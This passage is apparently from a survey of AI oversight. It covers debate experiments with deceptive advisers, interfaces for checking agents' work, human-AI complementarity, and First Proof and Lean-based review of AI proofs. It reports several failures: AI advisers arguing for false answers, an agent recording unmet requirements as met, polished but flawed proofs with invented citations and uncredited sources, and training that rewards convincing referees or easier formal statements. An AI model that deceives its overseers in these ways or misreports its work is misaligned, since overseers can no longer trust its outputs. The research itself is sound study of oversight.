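In a debate, the opponent has a reason to point out whatever the first speaker leaves out. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using questions about short stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters had the full text and could show the judge short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

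| Who argued | Judges' accuracy after a debate | Judges' accuracy with a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People, mostly competitive student debaters | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

Debate helped judges when people argued, but made no significant difference when GPT-4 did. One reason is that GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. When a single adviser argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time if the adviser was GPT-4 and 60% if it was a person. When GPT-4 was the single adviser and argued for the right answer, judges were right 74% of the time. GPT-4 also tended to repeat quotations and rarely addressed its opponent's points.

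Michael and colleagues examined the cases that judges got wrong. In 52% of the errors with a human adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of an adviser who was hiding it. Adding an opposing debater largely removes that problem. In 46% of the errors in human debates, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a lie. Better debaters and stricter rules could reduce these errors, although better debaters would also be better at lying.

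*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used more persuasive models on similar questions. The debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most convincing. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. With model judges, greater persuasiveness made debates more accurate and single advisers more misleading. On this task, then, added skill helped truthful debaters more than dishonest ones, as the theory of debate requires.

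The tests are less favourable to debate when it is compared with simply accepting a model's answer. Accepting the answer of an adviser who must argue for the wrong one half the time scores only 50%, but a model allowed to choose its own answer would be much harder to beat. In Khan and colleagues' tests, a model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, more often than people judging debates. Debate would still be valuable in the case it is meant for, where developers have reason to think that the model might deliberately give a false answer.

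The judges in these debates also had less information than the debaters, rather than less skill. They could understand every quotation and knew it was genuine. A genuine quotation from a proof is much less useful to a judge who can't follow the mathematics.

Michael and colleagues' judges also had no prior opinions about the stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people who already had views on the subject, using claims about COVID-19. Among judges with mainstream views, 8.6% of judgements went from right to wrong after a debate, compared with 22.9% after a conversation with a single adviser. Their confidence in answers that stayed wrong also rose less after debates. An opponent seems to protect people from a misleading adviser even when they already have views on the subject.

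### Interfaces for reviewing an agent's work

Some assistance only reorganises what the overseer sees. An AI agent that uses a web browser leaves a long record of pages visited and actions taken, which the overseer has to check for mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem at Microsoft, each with 12 people.

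In the first study, participants worked with an existing agent and often missed small errors that changed the result. For example, ten of twelve attempts to compare the cost of annual passes and day tickets for an aquarium ended with a wrong answer. The second study compared three ways of summarising the record. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and often justified approving a wrong result by saying the process looked reasonable.

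The researchers used these findings to build a new interface. It lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, marks each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown, and links each item to the relevant part of the record. In the third study, each participant judged four results with the old interface and four with the new one, and half of the results in each set were wrong.

| Measure | Old interface | New interface |
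|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is too small to mean much with 12 people. Participants worked faster and felt surer with the new interface, but the detailed figures imply that they approved 11 of the 24 wrong results with each interface, a false-positive rate of 46%. The whole gain in accuracy came from wrongly rejecting two fewer correct results with the new one.

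The green ticks may explain the misplaced confidence. The researchers added them by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded it as met. The interface made the agent's claims easier to read but gave participants no independent evidence about them.

### When a combination beats the better of its parts

Recchia and colleagues summarise a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, a person and an AI system working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination generally beat both when the person was better than the system, but generally did worse than the system alone when the system was better. Working together reduced performance on decisions and improved it on creating content. Experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall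 gain or loss, so the average loss may not apply to newer systems.

An overseer who makes a weak AI system more accurate can make a stronger one less accurate. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions, and an overseer overturns 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If the system is right 75% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers the overseer corrects 150 wrong ones and spoils 75 right ones, and accuracy rises to 82.5%. If the system is right 90% of the time, the overseer corrects 60 and spoils 90, and accuracy falls to 87%. At these rates, the overseer lowers accuracy once the system is right more than about 86% of the time. To improve a system above that level, the overseer has to become more accurate or intervene only where the system is likely to be wrong.

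In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared an AI rater with human raters at judging whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models were factually accurate. The AI rater used a search engine to check each sentence 50 times and took the most common verdict, with the share of runs that agreed as its measure of confidence. Overall, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of the human raters.

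However, the human majority was right on 71.3% of the 280 sentences where the AI rater's confidence was 62% or lower, while the AI rater was right on only 60.5%. Sending just these sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This is *human-AI complementarity*, in which people and AI together do better than either alone. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

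Jain and colleagues then compared nine kinds of AI assistance on the low-confidence sentences, each with a separate group of raters. Only one kind significantly improved average accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed raters search results and quotations that the AI rater had selected, but not the AI rater's reasoning or verdict. These raters did better than unaided raters when the AI rater's verdict was right (79.3% compared with 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did even better when the verdict was right, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing raters a one-round debate between two opposing AI arguments did not help in either case.

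Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when the raters were given quotations and decided by majority vote. Practice may explain part of the gain, because the comparison figure of 89.3% came from an earlier round. In a later round, unaided individual raters were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% at the start, and sending them the low-confidence sentences gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%. By then, the quotations no longer helped, and showing people the AI rater's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

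Splitting the work by confidence also leaves the AI rater's confident errors uncorrected. About 125 of its roughly 236 mistakes were on sentences above the confidence threshold, which no person reviewed. These mistakes made up three quarters of the errors that remained in the most accurate combination.

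## Expert checking of AI mathematics and physics

In most of the experiments so far, a better-informed person could have corrected the overseers, but the judges of new results in mathematics and physics are already the best-informed people. AI systems now write proofs and calculations that would take specialists days or months, so research problems can be used to test how well experts judge work near the limit of what they can do themselves.

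### The first round of First Proof

First Proof is a series of tests that use problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not published, so that no model can have read the answers. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas, which are minor theorems used to prove larger ones, and gave anyone a week to prove them. Discussion took place on a message board, without formal grading.

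OpenAI posted ten proofs that its in-house models had produced with feedback from human experts. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he and his colleagues thought six had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. The magazine's later article *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that five of OpenAI's proofs appeared correct. Google DeepMind's Aletheia agent seemed to have solved six problems, but experts disagreed about whether one of those proofs was valid.

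OpenAI's mistake is too little evidence for a reliable false-positive rate. If the five correct proofs were all among the six it had picked, OpenAI approved one of its five wrong proofs, or 20%, but with so few proofs the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 72%. The people judging the proofs also worked for the company that made them.

According to the later article, the errors escaped notice because models cited a published result as if it were stronger than it was, or made a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, found it hard to imagine anyone who understood the words in the proof making some of the mistakes. These are the unfamiliar errors described in the first section. A referee normally assumes that someone who writes fluently about a concept knows its definition, and so doesn't check.

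### The second round

For the second round, in June 2026, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

1. Mathematicians contributed problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. The organisers chose ten that several leading models had failed to solve in a preliminary test.
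2. Four AI systems had 24 hours to solve all ten without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The others were *harnesses*, programs that call such models many times and use them to check and improve the work.
3. Thirty specialists, three for each problem, met for two days. At least two of them refereed each solution, without knowing which system had written it.
4. Editors read the referees' reports and gave each solution one of four verdicts.

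A technical fault left one system without an answer to one problem, so there were 39 solutions.

| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only stylistic objections | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct, or correct mathematics with poor writing or citations | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | No clearly salvageable strategy | 19 |

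The first two verdicts counted as a pass, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. A solution with a real mathematical gap could still pass if the referee was sure that a competent mathematician could fix the gap without anyone needing to review the correction.

The editors' summaries give every referee's recommendation for 24 of the 39 solutions. The referees were unanimous on 22 of these. They were split between "essentially flawless" and "minor revisions" on one solution, and between "major revisions" and "reject" on another. Neither disagreement was about whether the solution should pass.

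That agreement is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the 24 were a random sample, which they weren't, finding no pass-or-fail disagreements would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 12%. Some solutions did fall close to the line, so Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credits the best system with "six or seven" problems. The referees were told to reach their own judgements, but they worked in the same place and could ask one another mathematical questions for clarification. Three referees could also agree because they all overlooked the same gap.

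### A new proof and a convincing failure

One problem was to determine whether a heat equation with random noise and an extremely irregular extra force could have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. Three mathematicians had needed four to five weeks to prove that it could not. ProofCouncil, a harness developed mainly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, proved the same thing by a different route and also obtained a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated its proof essentially flawless, so they could evidently recognise a correct argument even when it differed from the human solution.

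ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also claimed a complete proof of this result. At the key step, it treated a published theorem as holding everywhere, but the theorem holds only "almost everywhere", a technical term that allows exceptions. All three referees rejected the solution, and the editors thought a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error. An overseer who checked only the conclusion would have approved both proofs, because both reached the same true conclusion.

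Referees repeatedly noticed that the AI solutions worked through routine steps in meticulous detail and passed over the hardest ones. One solution explained that $(d-1)-b = d-b-1$. Another, on a problem about matroids (structures that generalise the idea of linear independence), covered easy material at length but treated the crucial step in one vague paragraph, citing important works that were irrelevant to the claim. On a geometry problem that no system solved, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but that paper contains no such theorem.

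Spot checks are of little use for proofs like these. If a proof has 100 steps and one gap, a referee who checks 20 steps at random will miss the gap 80% of the time. Specialists do much better because they know which step should be hard and check it first. The referees' comments show that they also had a human solution to compare with. A reviewer of a proof that no human could produce would have no such solution and might not know which steps were hard.

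Checking was slow even for the specialists. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that some correct solutions took a mathematician hours to decipher, and Abouzaid counted the difficulty of checking among the round's main findings. One referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to repair a flawed solution in operator algebras. The referees had two days, whereas journals typically take half a year or more to review a proof. Some gaps may well have gone unnoticed, since the medical reviewers in an earlier section found only about a third of the major errors planted in a paper.

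### The third round

In October 2026, thirty reviewers graded five systems on ten new problems whose human proofs ran up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that each problem had a correct solution from at least one system, if faults in citation and exposition are ignored. ProofCouncil solved nine and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone, solved seven. The other three systems solved four, three and none.

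Referees now scored correctness separately from exposition and attribution. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if its average was at least 0.5. A wrong proof could score below zero, while a blank or an admitted partial result scored zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that the evaluation therefore accounts for the burden of reading a wrong proof. It also warns against pooling the second and third rounds, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

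According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Siege, a system from Anthropic, left five problems blank and submitted solutions to five others, three of which passed. If a correct proof scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, submitting raises the expected score only when the chance of success is above one half, so a well-calibrated system would not send referees proofs that are probably wrong. But the score depends on the referees' approval, so a system trained on it would learn to estimate how likely a proof is to convince them.

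A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition, so even a system that is nearly always right can be hard to check.

### When the experts are wrong

Experts also reject correct work, as Chandra and colleagues did at first with several of GPT-6 Astra's answers in TheoPhysEval, the physics test from the first section. After they corrected their mistakes, 49 of the 50 answers were marked right, so most of the model's apparent errors were errors by the experts.

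These experts made ordinary mistakes in work they knew how to do. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, though specialists in neighbouring areas would need considerably longer. The mistakes were found because each problem had a definite answer, so when an expert and the model disagreed, at least one of them had to be wrong. If both had made the same mistake, there would have been no disagreement to investigate.

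A correct final answer can also hide a bad argument. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 step-by-step solutions that three models wrote for 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Of these solutions, 83 had the wrong answer, 130 had the right answer and no error in the reasoning, and 24 reached the right answer despite a false step. About one in six right answers therefore came with an error. The researchers recorded any false claim, even one made while trying an approach that the model then dropped, so some of these errors were harmless.

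The count of 24 depends on difficult judgements. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, and AI models independently labelled the same 174, partly by debating each other. The two sets of labels agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 79.3% of the time on whether the solution contained any error. When both included a first false step, it was the same step only 51.4% of the time. In a pilot study, pairs of human annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. The lead author had to settle the labels of 16 of the 24 solutions.

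Yeadon and colleagues then asked eight language models to find errors in the solutions, with and without access to the correct answer. Access to the answer raised the models' balanced accuracy (the average of the share of faulty solutions they flagged and the share of clean ones they passed) from 64% to 80%. But the models caught more errors only in solutions with a wrong final answer, and did no better on the 24 solutions that had a right final answer but contained a false step.

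The researchers also gave seven of the models a false answer and told them it was correct.

- When the false answer matched a solution's own wrong conclusion, the models flagged errors 66 percentage points less often than with the true answer, and 39 points less often than with no answer at all.
- When the false answer contradicted a sound solution, they flagged it 58 points more often. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they placed the supposed error in an intermediate step of the reasoning.

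A wrong answer key can therefore lead a judge to "find" a mistake in a correct argument, as well as to give it the wrong mark. People may resist this better than models do, but a physicist who marks a correct calculation against a mistaken solution faces the same risk. Faulty keys are common enough to matter. When the researchers looked closely at 99 of the exam's questions, they found 16 with a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible.

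### What computer-checked proof leaves to people

Mathematicians don't have to search a proof for faulty steps if it is written in a formal language such as Lean. The definitions, theorem and proof are all written as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that mathematicians then don't need to trust the AI model, but still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters.

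Formal proof checking can save experts a huge amount of reading. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a mathematician named Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026 that consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note. Reading the Lean at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years. The Lean kernel checks the proof instead, and the hypothesis itself takes only a few lines to state with standard definitions.

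Other theorems are much harder to state. In 2026 OpenAI produced a formal proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. Such a theorem asserts that an object with certain listed properties exists. If the list is incomplete, a different and perhaps simpler object may satisfy it, and even a flawless proof then establishes less than its author announced.

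A committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. By 25 November, Douglas and colleagues had found the formal theorem "initially a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's construction passed. They also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work it relied on.

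An overseer who relied on the kernel alone would have accepted a theorem that did not support the announcement. The committee's tests were a human judgement about what makes something Yang–Mills theory, and if all five members had forgotten a necessary property, no computer check would have revealed the omission. The same weakness could affect training. If developers let a policy write its own formal statements and reward it whenever the kernel accepts a proof, the training will favour statements that are easier to prove than the ones the developers meant.

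Checking statements also takes time, and AI systems can produce results in bulk. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in a single day. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. About 216 of the 372 results had no complete formal proof. First Proof's second round used 60 referee-days on 39 solutions, and at that rate checking these 216 would take about 330 referee-days.

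No kernel can assess what a result is worth. In the second round of First Proof, three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a published proof by the problem's author, and none credited it properly. All three solutions passed because the grading put correctness first. The value of a question is even harder to judge, and there is no answer key to check such a judgement against. Nikhil Srivastava, another organiser, told Moskowitz about a colleague who used AI to generate 100 research questions over several months and considered one of them really good.

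### Why these cases give no error rate

First Proof uses the referees' verdicts as gold labels, so a wrong proof that every referee accepted counts as a success. The physics calculations have the opposite bias, since experts looked for their own mistakes where the model had disagreed with them. OpenAI's rejected proof is a mistaken approval and the TheoPhysEval corrections are mistaken rejections, but they come from different people judging different kinds of work, so they can't be combined into one rate. First Proof's organisers also chose problems that earlier models had failed to solve, which affects how many wrong proofs the referees saw and how hard those were to detect.

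Formal proof could supply some of the missing labels. Researchers could try to translate a sample of refereed solutions, including rejected ones, into Lean. A successful translation would confirm an approval or expose a mistaken rejection. A failed translation would be harder to interpret, because a correct proof may be difficult to formalise.

Even a reliable error rate for proofs might be a poor guide to other research. Mathematics is close to the best case for the idea that checking is easier than producing, because the whole argument is on the page and an objection can often be settled beyond dispute. When one First Proof solution relied on a false lemma, for instance, the referees constructed an explicit counterexample. Objections to much of the AI safety research that Bowkis and colleagues worry about can't be settled this way. A counterexample won't resolve a disagreement about how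 much an experiment on one model reveals about another, and the evidence reviewers need may be in experiments that the AI agent ran but left out of its report.
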